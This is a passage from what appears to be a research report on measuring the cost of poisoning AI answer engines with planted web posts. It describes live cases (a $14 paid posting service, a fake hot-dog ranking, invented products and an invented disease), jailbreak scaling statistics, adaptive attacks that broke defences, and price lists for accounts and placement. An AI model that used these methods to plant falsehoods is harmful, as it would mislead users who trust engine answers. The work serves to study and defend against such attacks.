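An attacker can also pay someone else to do the posting. Before buying such a service, Liu and colleagues invented "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", a research technique with its own abbreviations and statistics, and confirmed that ten answer engines and three web search engines had no information about it. They then posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication and approached a vendor who advertised publicly.

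The vendor offered to rewrite the researchers' material and asked which engines they wanted to reach. They chose the cheapest option, aimed at the Chinese web. The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44, the vendor had delivered 13 posts on five sites, including five posts on Sohu and four on Toutiao, a news platform owned by ByteDance. The researchers opened every post without logging in to confirm that the public could read it, then began to question the engines. At 19:44, 88 minutes after the payment, Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated the invented details.

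The posts came from accounts with a history of writing about unrelated businesses, so the vendor evidently had a stock of established accounts. A newcomer would first have to build these up, and Toutiao, for instance, requires authors to have at least 1,000 followers. The $14 is therefore the price for a vendor's customer, not for someone starting without accounts.

A single purchase is good evidence that such a service exists and can work. The markers and the timing make another explanation unlikely, and the researchers didn't depend on the vendor's own report. But one purchase is very weak evidence of how often the service works. One success in one attempt can't rule out a success rate as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence. The researchers also report no repeated questions after 19:44, so the case doesn't show what share of Doubao's users would have received the invented details, or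 for how long.

Journalists had got a similar result with a different tool a few weeks before the Fudan group's publishing tests. For a consumer-rights programme broadcast on March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider promote a wristband that didn't exist, the Apollo-9. According to the China Media Project (2026), the insider used a GEO program bought openly on a Chinese shopping site to produce fake specifications, reviews and expert endorsements. A popular chatbot recommended the device within hours, and several did so after three days. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that the advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors". However, the programme's makers had good reason to show an attempt that worked, and these reports give no count of the answers that left out the wristband.

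### The BBC's hot-dog champion

The best-known live test in English cost almost nothing. In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not pick up the claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

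At first, the engines' answers sometimes included a remark that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a statement that it was not satire, which seemed to work, as he recalls in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*. He revised the text in response to the engines' answers, much as the optimizing attacks in the laboratory do. He says the false answer lasted for weeks. But he doesn't report when he questioned the engines or how many answers he collected, so his test, like the $14 purchase, gives a cost for changing some answers but no success rate.

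Google's answer changed shortly after Germain contacted the company. When Gizmodo asked the question again after his story came out, Google replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating, and ChatGPT, when pressed for real data, called the claim misleading or humorous. The apparent correction may have been specific to that claim, since by then Germain's BBC article and others had explained the hoax. He had also published a page about traffic police who were hula-hooping champions. When the host of a later Scientific American interview with him asked Google about them, its AI Overview presented the invented officers as real.

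An attempt to repeat the trick on the original subject failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article saying she had won a later contest, but the engine she tried still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim by then had support from several blog posts and the BBC article, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, the first false claim to fill a gap makes it harder for later ones to replace it, and text that debunks a claim can help spread it for a time.

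Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. They also pointed out that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating journalist is. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of harm, and Gizmodo found no search interest in the subject. Google later revised its spam policy to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses. The company calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. On the day of the update, Germain found someone else using the same trick.

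Differences between the tests could explain why Germain succeeded with his own little-visited website while the Fudan group's 40 WordPress posts went uncited. Germain's subject had no competing pages, while the Fudan group's travel destinations were real places with some coverage. An engine may also find an established personal site more easily than a site with no history.

The length of a test may matter as much. According to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, the marketer Deana Burke bought a web domain for $11.25 in July 2026 and spent about an hour building a three-page site for a deodorant that didn't exist. About three weeks later, ChatGPT was recommending it. Burke had also written a Substack article about the deodorant, according to MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), so the site may not have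 been the only cause. But in a one-week test like the one in Fudan, her site could have been counted as a failure. Testers who report that a method doesn't work should say how long they waited.

Burke's result and CCTV's also show that invented products can reach people who have never heard of them and only ask what to buy. Neither result measures how often this happens, and the Fudan group's keyboard test suggests that it may be rare in a crowded market.

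### Ethics of planting false text

A live test puts falsehoods where anyone can find them, so researchers have to limit the damage in advance. Liu and colleagues excluded medicine, finance, politics and public safety. They deleted the posts on their own accounts within four weeks of each phase, watched for other sites repeating them, and questioned the engines again afterwards. They also informed all ten engine operators, six of which acknowledged the report. They are withholding the templates they used to write the articles.

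These precautions had gaps. The group couldn't delete the vendor's 13 posts and could only ask the vendor and the sites to do so. Its travel articles also seem to break its own rule against safety claims. They were about real destinations. One promoted camping close to a lava lake, and its counterpart warned of toxic gas there. The claims were meant to help trace the articles, but a traveller who saw them in an answer would not have known that. An invented place would have been safer, but the researchers would have learned less about subjects with some genuine coverage.

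Answer engines can also present an invented subject as real. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed). She had consulted doctors and patients about how to avoid harm, and the papers contained many warnings. One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

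Then a peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited the condition as real. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says this made the chatbots more inclined to treat it as genuine. The preprint server has removed both papers, but the researchers cannot control the article that cited them. Such copying also spoils the measurement, because once other people repeat a marker, its appearance in an answer no longer shows that the engine used the tester's page. The attack then appears to have taken four documents when it actually took five.

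Some researchers have decided against live tests altogether. The Cornell Tech group altered search results in the laboratory, but according to Search Engine Journal, it could not have planted text for OpenAI's and Google's commercial research tools without crossing an ethical line. For those tools, the group measured only how often they cited user-written pages. This approach harms nobody, but it doesn't produce the adoption rate needed to calculate the cost of manipulation.

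### Why the results don't extend to elections or medicine

The ethical rules also limit researchers to measuring how hard it is to change answers on harmless topics. Usually, few people have written about these topics, and no company, doctor or election official is watching for errors, so the answers are probably the easiest on the web to change. If three posts change an answer about an invented bookstore, researchers can't use that number to estimate how many posts it would take to change an answer about a polling date or the side effects of a common drug.

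Bixonimania, though a medical example, gives some idea of the difference. The chatbots readily described it when asked about it by name. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested the invented one only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. Real patients start from symptoms, so for them the planted text had to compete with existing medical writing about sore eyes.

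Nobody knows how much more it would cost to manipulate an answer on a well-covered topic. The nearest thing to a measurement is the Fudan group's opinion topic, where the marker appeared in about 1% of answers across the week. But that test used only nine articles, by people who followed the sites' rules. Someone prepared to buy old accounts and fake engagement, or to publish hundreds of articles, might do much better, so the low rate doesn't guarantee that such answers are safe.

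Researchers can get somewhat closer without spreading dangerous claims by placing invented products in markets with different numbers of real competitors, keeping the questions the same, and measuring how quickly adoption falls as the number of competitors rises. They can test claims that contradict settled facts about real medicines or elections only in a closed copy of an engine.

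## Estimating the cost curve and finding the cheapest attack

A cost curve shows the highest success rate that any known attack method reaches at each level of spending. The cost at a threshold τ is the lowest spending at which the curve reaches τ. The invented engine Birch, for example, repeated the false museum charge in 30% of its answers after five posts and in 52% after ten, so its cost at τ = 50% is at most ten posts.

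Measuring every point on the curve would be expensive, so jailbreak researchers calculate part of it from a model of how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. Their methods need several changes before they can be used for planted web text.

### Repeated attempts

In the simplest model, every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If τ is the required chance of at least one success, the attacker needs

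n = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With p = 5%, that is 14 attempts for τ = 50%, 45 for τ = 90% and 90 for τ = 99%.

These numbers are the budgets an attacker needs, which are larger than the average amount spent. An attacker who stops at the first success uses about 10 attempts on average from a budget of 14, and 18 from a budget of 45. *TRACE* (2026) uses a third figure, the expected cost per success, which is the average spending divided by the success rate. In this example it is 20 attempts for either budget. This figure suits an attacker who would be happy with any success, but it doesn't show the budget needed to reach a given threshold.

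### When questions differ

The formula fails if some questions are harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of first attempts, averaged over 100 questions. If every question has p = 5%, 45 attempts on each will change the answers to about 90 of them. But the average would also be 5% if half the questions had p = 10% and the answers to the other half could never be changed. In that case, 45 attempts on each question would change just under 50 answers, and more attempts could not raise the total above 50.

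Real tests show a milder version of this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaks. On each task, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, however, the average chance of failure across all tasks fell far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts.

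For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). Reaching a 90% average success rate then takes 9 attempts, and reaching 99% takes 99. If every question instead had the same 50% success rate, it would take only 4 and 7 attempts. Almost all of the extra attempts are needed because of the few questions with very low success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate follows a power law only if enough questions have success rates close to zero. For one model in their data, no questions had rates that low, since every one eventually worked, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

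Testers measure these low rates least accurately. With 100 attempts per question, a success rate of 0.1% usually looks the same as zero. The top of a cost curve therefore depends on the questions the tester knows least about.

### Budget@τ

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to predict the top of the curve from a small sample. Their measure, Budget@τ, is the predicted number of attempts per question needed to succeed on a share τ of the questions.

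They make n attempts on every question and count the successes. Then they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to describe how success rates vary between questions. One of the parameters, α, determines how quickly the remaining failures disappear as attempts increase. If S is the share of questions on which at least one of the n attempts succeeded, the prediction is

Budget@τ ≈ n × ((1 − S) / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

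For example, if 100 attempts succeed on 80% of questions and α is 0.5, reaching 95% takes 100 × (0.20/0.05)² = 1,600 attempts. If α is 1, it takes 400. A small α means that many questions have very low success rates, so reaching a high threshold takes many attempts. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, which contradicts their own formula.

They checked three predictions for τ = 95%, each based on 200 attempts per question. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but the extrapolations were short, since none of the actual numbers is more than two and a half times the 200 attempts already made. In a longer extrapolation, they used 100 attempts per question to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a method that assumed each question's true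 success rate equaled its observed rate.

A small error in the success rate can still cause a large error in the cost, because the curve is nearly flat near the top. In the example above, if the tester knows only that α is between 0.4 and 0.6, the budget could be from about 1,000 to 3,200 attempts.

The cheapest method can also depend on the threshold. Against one model, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack. A tester who compared only first attempts would have chosen the wrong method for any high threshold.

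The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in 9 of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. In the other three, too many questions had success rates near 0 or 100%. The basic model also assumes that the attack eventually succeeds on every question. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which it never succeeds on a share π of the questions, so the curve levels off at 1 − π and any higher threshold has an infinite cost. Testers would want this version for answer engines, where some facts may be too well documented to overturn, but they would have to estimate π from questions whose answers had not changed yet, and some of those might still change.

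Feng and colleagues also simulated different ways to divide a fixed number of attempts among questions. With 10,000 attempts, they estimated α best by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 questions. Someone testing an answer engine would likewise learn more by spreading attempts across many topics than by repeatedly testing a few.

### Compute to τ% risk

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacks by operation count, which requires no extrapolation. For each limit from one to ten steps, they record the share of targets on which the attack succeeded and the average number of operations used per target, including targets on which it failed. The compute to τ% risk is the average number of operations at the first limit where the success rate reaches τ%. Because an attack stops once it succeeds, this average is smaller than the compute an attacker would have to keep in reserve.

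Attacks with similar success rates can require quite different amounts of computation. The same attack succeeded within ten steps on 99% of targets against a model with 0.5 billion parameters and on 94% against a related model with 7 billion. To reach a 50% success rate, it needed 8.2 trillion operations against the smaller model and 22.8 trillion against the larger. Some of that gap may reflect the larger model's use of more operations for every reply rather than greater resistance to the attack.

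The absolute numbers are also doubtful. The published formula includes an 8-billion-parameter model that judges each reply. By that formula, a single judgment of about 2,000 tokens takes 32 trillion operations, more than either total. Anyone who publishes a cost should give enough detail for readers to check it this way.

A single threshold can hide differences between attacks that never reach it. Against the model with one round of safety training, two attacks never reached 50%, but they succeeded on 42% and 31% of targets within ten steps. Averaged over the test, the better one gained seven times as much success per operation. Publishing the whole curve would show these differences.

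Other researchers count calls to the target model. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, so one attack may get far more calls than another. The paper instead compares attacks under a shared limit. But *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal costs. It recommends separately counting calls to the target, calls that write the attack and calls that judge the result, including failed calls and retries.

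### Attempts that interact, take days and leave traces

A jailbreaker needs only one success and can keep the output, but someone who plants a page needs the false answer to recur. If one post changes 5% of answers, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 visitors will read the false answer, but the share of changed answers is still 5%. For planted text, the formula therefore has to treat a whole campaign as one attempt, which succeeds only if it changes the required share of answers.

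The posts within a campaign can't be treated as independent attempts either. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulated search that always returned ten documents. When one of them was fabricated, a model accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time. When five or more were, it accepted the claim at least 98.0% of the time. If five documents had each had an independent 88.1% chance of getting the claim accepted, the rate would have been 99.998%. The remaining rejections were probably of claims that the model tended to reject however many documents repeated them.

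Extra posts can even weaken a campaign. Liu and colleagues list near-identical posts on several sites and posting times that are close together among the possible signs of a paid campaign. A moderator who notices the pattern may delete all the posts at once.

Testers should therefore measure success at several numbers of posts instead of extrapolating from one. They could prepare a few dozen similar invented topics, assign them at random to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 posts, and publish all the posts on the same day. With several topics at each number, one unusual topic would be less likely to distort the curve. The topics without posts would show how often the target answer appears anyway. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends a similar baseline, in which testers repeat the unaltered request for as many attempts as the attack is allowed.

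A report should give the elapsed days as well as the spending, because an attacker can spend more to finish sooner. Suppose each one-week campaign has a p = 5% chance of success and the attacker has a budget of 14 campaigns. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success uses about 10 campaigns on average, but can take up to 14 weeks. Running all 14 at once gives the same chance of success in one week, but the attacker pays for every campaign.

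Live attempts can also affect later ones on the same topic, because engines may keep citing deleted pages and other sites may have copied them. Testers can avoid this by using a new topic each time or working in a closed system. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes tests on a mock search interface that put nothing on the open web. Testers can reset such a system to the same starting state and repeat an attempt hundreds of times. This would give them the shape of the cost curve, which they could compare with results from a few live campaigns.

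### Few topics and unfinished tests

Liu and colleagues succeeded with nine of ten invented topics, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60–98% for the true success rate. Nine successes out of ten would be unsurprising at any rate in that range. The result therefore doesn't show whether three posts per topic are enough to meet a 90% threshold, even if a single citation or marker counts as success. With 90 successes out of 100 topics, the interval would narrow to 83–94% and still include the threshold.

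Asking more questions about the same topics adds little information about other topics. The citation rate across all 2,100 answers was 32.4%, with a published interval of only 30.4–34.4%, but the rates for single topics ranged from 0% to 58.1%. Counting each of the ten topics as one observation gives an interval of roughly 21–44%, which is a better guide to what would happen with a new topic.

A test with no successes also puts an upper limit on the true success rate. None of Perplexity's 35 answers about the invented concept contained a marker, but the true rate could be as high as 9.9%. Yuanbao, Tencent's engine, also had none, but from only five answers, so its rate could be as high as 43.4%. As a rule of thumb, after n independent failures the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that a campaign works less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 failed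 campaigns. At a 1% success rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 campaigns. Nobody is likely to run 300 live campaigns against one engine, so live tests alone can't show that an answer is very expensive to change.

Sometimes a tester knows only that the cost exceeds the budget. Liu and colleagues' 40 posts on their own WordPress site received no citations within a week, so the cost by that route was more than 40 posts for that week. Statisticians call such a value censored, and treating it as exactly 40 would make the average cost too low. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) averages this way, counting each failure as the full limit of five attempts. If the answers to three questions out of ten changed on the first attempt and the other seven did not change within five, the average would be 3.8. That is the average number of attempts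 the tester made, but the other seven answers might need 500 attempts to change, or might never change.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) handles unfinished tests the way medical researchers handle patients still alive when a trial ends. It estimates the share of targets broken by each stage with the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses every test for as long as it lasted. Suppose five posts on each of ten questions have changed four answers. The tester runs out of time for three of the other six questions and continues with the rest, and one more answer changes by the twentieth post. The method multiplies the 60% of answers unchanged after five posts by the two thirds of continued tests that stayed unchanged, which gives 40%. The estimated success rate at 20 posts is therefore 60%. Ignoring the unfinished tests would give 71%, and counting them as failures would give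 50%.

The calculation is fair only if the tests ended for reasons unrelated to the questions' difficulty. If moderators had banned the accounts, they would have stopped an attacker too. The tester should then count those campaigns as failures, or add the cost of new accounts and continue.

Talokar and colleagues also reduce each curve to one number by adding up the success rates at every stage. A model that reaches 60% at the first of ten stages and stays there scores 6.0, while one that stays at zero until it reaches 60% at the tenth scores 0.6. The sum distinguishes a quick failure from a slow one, but it depends on where the test stops and doesn't replace reporting the cost of reaching a stated success rate.

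Choosing the cheapest of many methods introduces a bias in the other direction. Suppose a tester tries 20 methods five times each, and every method has a true success rate of 10%. There is an 82% chance that at least one method will succeed two or more times, so it will appear to work at least 40% of the time and its cost will look far too low. Testing the winning method again on new questions and reporting only that result corrects this bias. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* similarly recommends that researchers separate the evaluations that guided an attack from those used for the final score.

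### Why a weak tester reports a high cost

Apart from such luck, a weak tester is more likely to report too high a cost, because a method the tester misses can't lower the reported figure. This gives developers an incentive to hire testers with little time or skill, which could make their engines look more expensive to manipulate than they are.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 language-model defences against jailbreaks or instructions hidden in the material a model reads. These defences had originally seemed strong because their developers had usually tested them only with a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and adjusted their attacks to suit each defence. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the tailored ones.

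The attacker's knowledge also mattered. One defence relied on keeping part of its procedure secret. An automated search with no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of its design succeeded 95%. Reports of a cost figure should therefore include what the testers knew about the engine.

These results don't measure the cost of an attack. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves large computing resources because they wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, and they left cheaper attacks to later research. A defence that makes attacks a hundred times more expensive could still fail their test. To estimate a cost curve, testers need to be just as persistent and to record everything they spend.

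### Ways to find cheaper attacks

A fixed set of attacks is the cheapest test to run, and because the attacks stay the same, it is useful for checking whether an update has made an engine worse. But developers can adapt to the set, and it contains only methods somebody has already found. When Nasr and colleagues compared methods on a selected group of scenarios, fixed attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded on 69% of the scenarios, and participants in an open contest collectively succeeded on all of them.

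Automated search can try thousands of variations and record the cost of each. It needs quick feedback, so it suits a closed copy of an engine much better than the live web. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker up to ten rounds of feedback and refines the attack separately for each defence. It cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. But a search can also end up exploiting mistakes in the program that scores the attacks, so people should check the winning attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did.

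People are better than automated searches at finding new kinds of attack. A small expert team can study how an engine chooses its sources and look for a route that an automated search would never consider. However, the results depend on who is on the team and how long they work, and skilled people are expensive. An open contest draws on more varied ideas. Nasr and colleagues held one with more than 500 participants.

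The contest's 100% isn't directly comparable with the 69% for automated search, because it combines the efforts of everyone who took part. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of breaking a defence, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would succeed. A contest is therefore a good way to discover that a cheap attack exists, but the effort of finding it includes the losers' hours as well as the winner's. Once the method is known, others can repeat it without doing that work, so a report should give the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of using it.

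Organisers can collect some of this information as the contest runs. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants looked for ways past filters that block harmful requests and reported how long each attempt took to develop. The researchers also counted queries, but only for participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who weren't really attacking. Self-reported hours are imprecise but better than no record. For answer engines, the contest would have to use a closed copy of the web, since hundreds of people competing to plant falsehoods on the real one would do the damage that the test is meant to prevent. The prize that finally attracts a successful entry could also serve as a rough estimate of the attack's price.

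A sensible programme would combine automated search with experts, add a contest when the budget allows, and add each new method to the fixed set used to test later versions of the engine. The tester should also publish how the lowest known cost changed during testing. If it fell from 40 posts to 12 in the first 100 hours and stayed there for another 400, readers have some reason to rely on 12. If it reached 12 only in the final hour, a longer test would probably have found an attack that needed fewer posts.

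## Converting posts, tokens and labour into money

Someone who learns that ten posts would put a false admission fee into an engine's answers still doesn't know whether the attack would cost $10 or $10,000. To find out, a tester has to list everything the attacker uses, price each item and decide how to divide the cost of preparation among targets. Most available prices come from vendors who sell fake accounts or visibility in AI answers, and these prices vary widely by country and website.

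### The price list

| Input | How to price it | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a method that works | Hours of skilled work at a stated wage | Once |
| Accounts | Market price per working account | Once per set of accounts |
| Site reputation | Price of an established account or site, or the hours spent building one up | Once per set |
| Writing | Charges for a language model, plus someone's time to check the text | For each question |
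| Placement | A vendor's price per post, or posting time at a stated wage | For each question |
| Testing queries | The engine's price per query, or the time spent asking | Partly once, partly for each question |
| Replacing deleted posts | Price per post times the expected number of deletions | For as long as the change must last |
| Waiting | The price of avoiding it, or else a number of days | For each question |
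| Legal risk | Chance of a penalty times its size | Depends on the attacker |

A vendor's price usually covers several cost items. Liu and colleagues paid $14 for the use of established accounts, the rewriting and the placement, so a tester who starts from that price shouldn't add those items again. The tester can price an attack both as a purchase and as the attacker's own work, and report the lower price.

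The cost of replacing deleted posts depends on how long the change has to last. If sites delete a share d of the posts each week and the attacker replaces them at once, keeping k posts online for T weeks takes about k(1 + dT) posts in total. For example, if sites delete 20% of the posts each week, keeping three online for ten weeks takes about nine posts.

Waiting has a market price only when someone sells a way to avoid it. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, lists a shop that asked ¥6.6, or about 90 cents, for a three-month-old Gmail account. If the account works as advertised, a buyer can pay less than a dollar to skip three months of waiting. When nobody sells a way to avoid the wait, it is better to report the number of days than to invent a price.

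Legal risk is the hardest row to fill in because nobody has a good estimate of its probability. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 adds $500 to the expected cost, which could easily exceed all the other inputs combined. Police do act against suppliers. According to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*, the authorities shut down a network's main websites and seized its servers in October 2025. That network was linked to thousands of fraud cases and more than $5.25 million in damages, so the case is a poor guide to the risk for someone who posts a false museum charge. A tester could leave legal risk out of the total and describe it separately, but the total would then be too low for an established company, which has more to lose than an anonymous individual.

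### Sharing the preparation among many questions

An attacker who has worked out which sites an engine cites can use that knowledge again for the next question. Accounts also serve several questions, until a site bans them. So the cost per question is

F/N + A/L + v,

where F is the preparation done once, N is the number of questions the attacker targets, A is the cost of a set of accounts, L is the number of questions that set serves before it has to be replaced, and v is the spending on each question. If only a share s of the questions reach the success threshold, the cost per changed answer is (F/N + A/L + v)/s.

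In this invented example, preparation takes 20 hours at $30 an hour (F = $600), a $50 set of accounts lasts for ten questions, each question costs another $20 (v = $20), and 60% of attempts succeed. Someone with a single target spends $670 on one attempt. With ten targets, the cost per question is $60 + $5 + $20 = $85, or about $142 per changed answer. With 1,000 targets, preparation adds only $0.60 per question, so the cost falls to $25.60 per question, or about $43 per changed answer.

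Manipulating the same engine can therefore cost $670 or $25.60 per question, depending on how many other answers the attacker wants to change. The definition used here concerns one question, so the tester should set N to 1 and include the cost of everything the stated adversary doesn't already have. But a marketing agency with hundreds of clients would have a much larger N. If a report gives F, A, L and v separately, readers can choose the N that fits the attacker they worry about.

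The formula also shows how different defences raise the cost. A site that bans fake accounts sooner reduces L. If an engine changes how it picks sources every month, the attacker has to repeat the preparation, so N can't be larger than the number of questions targeted in a month. For an attacker with 1,000 targets, making the preparation ten times as expensive would add $5.40 per question in the example above, about the same as the $5 added by halving L.

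### Publishing on the sites that engines cite

Estimating the price of placement requires knowing what barriers a new account faces before it can publish a page. In April 2026, the Fudan group tested these barriers on 22 sites whose pages the engines often cited. They tried to open three accounts on each site and publish up to 20 harmless posts from every account that worked. They then rated each barrier low, medium or high, based on the test results and each site's published rules.

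Nineteen of the 22 sites had a low or medium barrier to opening an account, and 15 of those also had a low or medium barrier to posting. On 18 sites, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible delay. Most of the Chinese sites asked for a phone number, while several of the English-language ones needed only an email address.

The other sites had high barriers of different kinds. Sohu and NetEase wanted proof of the user's real name. Yahoo accepted posts only from partner media. Reddit required karma, a score that an account earns from other users' votes, and its communities were strict about deleting posts. Each barrier needs its own row in a price list. An attacker might have to borrow an identity to pass a real-name check, and might have to spend weeks participating normally to earn karma or buy somebody else's account.

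Posting limits make manipulation either slower or more expensive. CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, allowed each account two posts a day, so publishing twenty posts would take ten days with one account or one day with ten accounts.

These ratings probably understate what an attacker would face, because the test posts were benign and moderators had less reason to remove them. The 15 of 22 figure doesn't represent the whole web, because the researchers picked sites that engines cite often and that seemed to accept public posts. Even so, between six and ten of each engine's ten most-cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users, with an average of 8.2.

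### The content-injection barrier

A tester can't register accounts on every site an engine cites, so two studies of political answers used a quicker method. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the content-injection barrier, which is how hard it is in practice to publish content with a given level of publisher authority. The paper assigns each cited page to a category based on who publishes it.

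| Category | Publishers |
|---|---|
| Primary | The political party that the question is about |
| Opponent | Rival parties |
| Low barrier | Social platforms, forums, blogs and other self-owned sites |
| Medium barrier | News media and companies, which have editors but may have a bias |
| High barrier | Universities and governments, whose authors are expected to be neutral |

Two language models with web search identify the publisher from the page's address and the registration record of its domain. When the models disagree, the researchers decide. The researchers look at the publisher because a page's appearance is easy to fake. Their follow-up, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026), cites an operation called Doppelganger that set up more than 700 sites imitating real news outlets.

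In September 2025, the first study asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 20 policy and ideology questions about each of nine Japanese and five American parties, repeating each question five times. For the Japanese parties, 61–63% of each model's citations were to the party's own site. For the American parties, the share was 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 28% for Claude and 27% for Gemini. Low-barrier pages made up 31% of Gemini's citations for the American parties and 20% for the Japanese parties, but only 7% of GPT-5's citations for the Japanese parties. The paper's introduction says low-barrier sources account for about 30% of citations, which is true only of Gemini's answers about American parties.

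The second study collected 3,861 answers to new questions in May 2026. GPT-5 now cited almost no low-barrier pages (0.1% or less in both countries) and took 67% of its American and 83% of its Japanese citations from the parties themselves. Gemini still took 13% of its American and 17% of its Japanese citations from low-barrier pages. Claude relied most on the medium category, which supplied 59% of its American citations. The questions, some of the parties and the version of Gemini had all changed since 2025, so differences between the two studies don't show that any engine became safer. Telling the models about the user's politics barely changed the kinds of sources they cited.

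Mochizuki and colleagues also conclude that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. Only 1% of Claude's and Gemini's citations about the Republican Party came from the party itself, compared with about 20% for the American opposition parties. For GPT-5 the shares were 10% and 87%. But three of the four opposition parties are small and attract little coverage. The 2025 results showed low shares of primary sources for both the Republicans and the Democrats, so party size may matter more than being in power. Most of the other sources cited about the Republican Party were also in the medium category, which made up 79% of citations for Claude and 59% for Gemini. An outsider can't easily publish an article in a newspaper, so an attack isn't necessarily cheaper when fewer official sources are cited.

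The barrier ranks difficulty without attaching dollar values, and it can conflict with direct tests. The 2025 paper gives Reddit as an example of a low-barrier source because registration is enough, but Liu and colleagues found high barriers there. A self-hosted blog is easy to publish on and also counts as low-barrier, yet 40 posts on the Fudan group's own WordPress site went uncited. The paper about bixonimania, an invented eye disease, got onto a preprint server, which a classifier could well label as academic and therefore high-barrier.

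An engine can also cite a page without adopting what it says. The first study compared sentences in each answer with sentences in the pages it cited, and low-barrier pages tended to match the answers less closely than official or academic ones. The categories are an easy way to find where an attacker might try to publish. To estimate a cost from them, a tester would have to take the cheapest sites in each category, price a post on them and measure how often the engine repeats what the post says.

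### What vendors ask

Liu and colleagues surveyed companies that offer to improve a client's visibility in AI answers. They searched Google, Bing, Baidu, GitHub and a Chinese second-hand marketplace between January 2025 and March 2026, and found 13 providers, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-language market. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year (about $23 a month) to $1,130 a month in the Chinese market, and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market. The highest monthly price was more than 100 times the lowest.

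Prices vary so widely partly because the companies sell different things. All five English-market providers advertise monitoring AI answers and helping with content, but none advertises placing posts on other people's sites. Their prices can't serve as the price of placement, but a tester might use them for the testing row, since clients pay these providers to keep checking what the engines answer. According to the study's table, six of the eight Chinese-market providers offer placement, though the study's text counts three. One of them charges $700 a quarter for posts on more than 12 sites.

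These are asking prices, and the client counts, from 5 to more than 800, are also the companies' own figures. The survey doesn't report how many posts a subscription includes or how many answers change, so a subscription price can't be converted into a cost per changed answer. The $14 purchase is more useful because the researchers counted what they received. The same vendor also offered a self-service option for $70 and a managed one for $140 a year.

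### The price of a fake account

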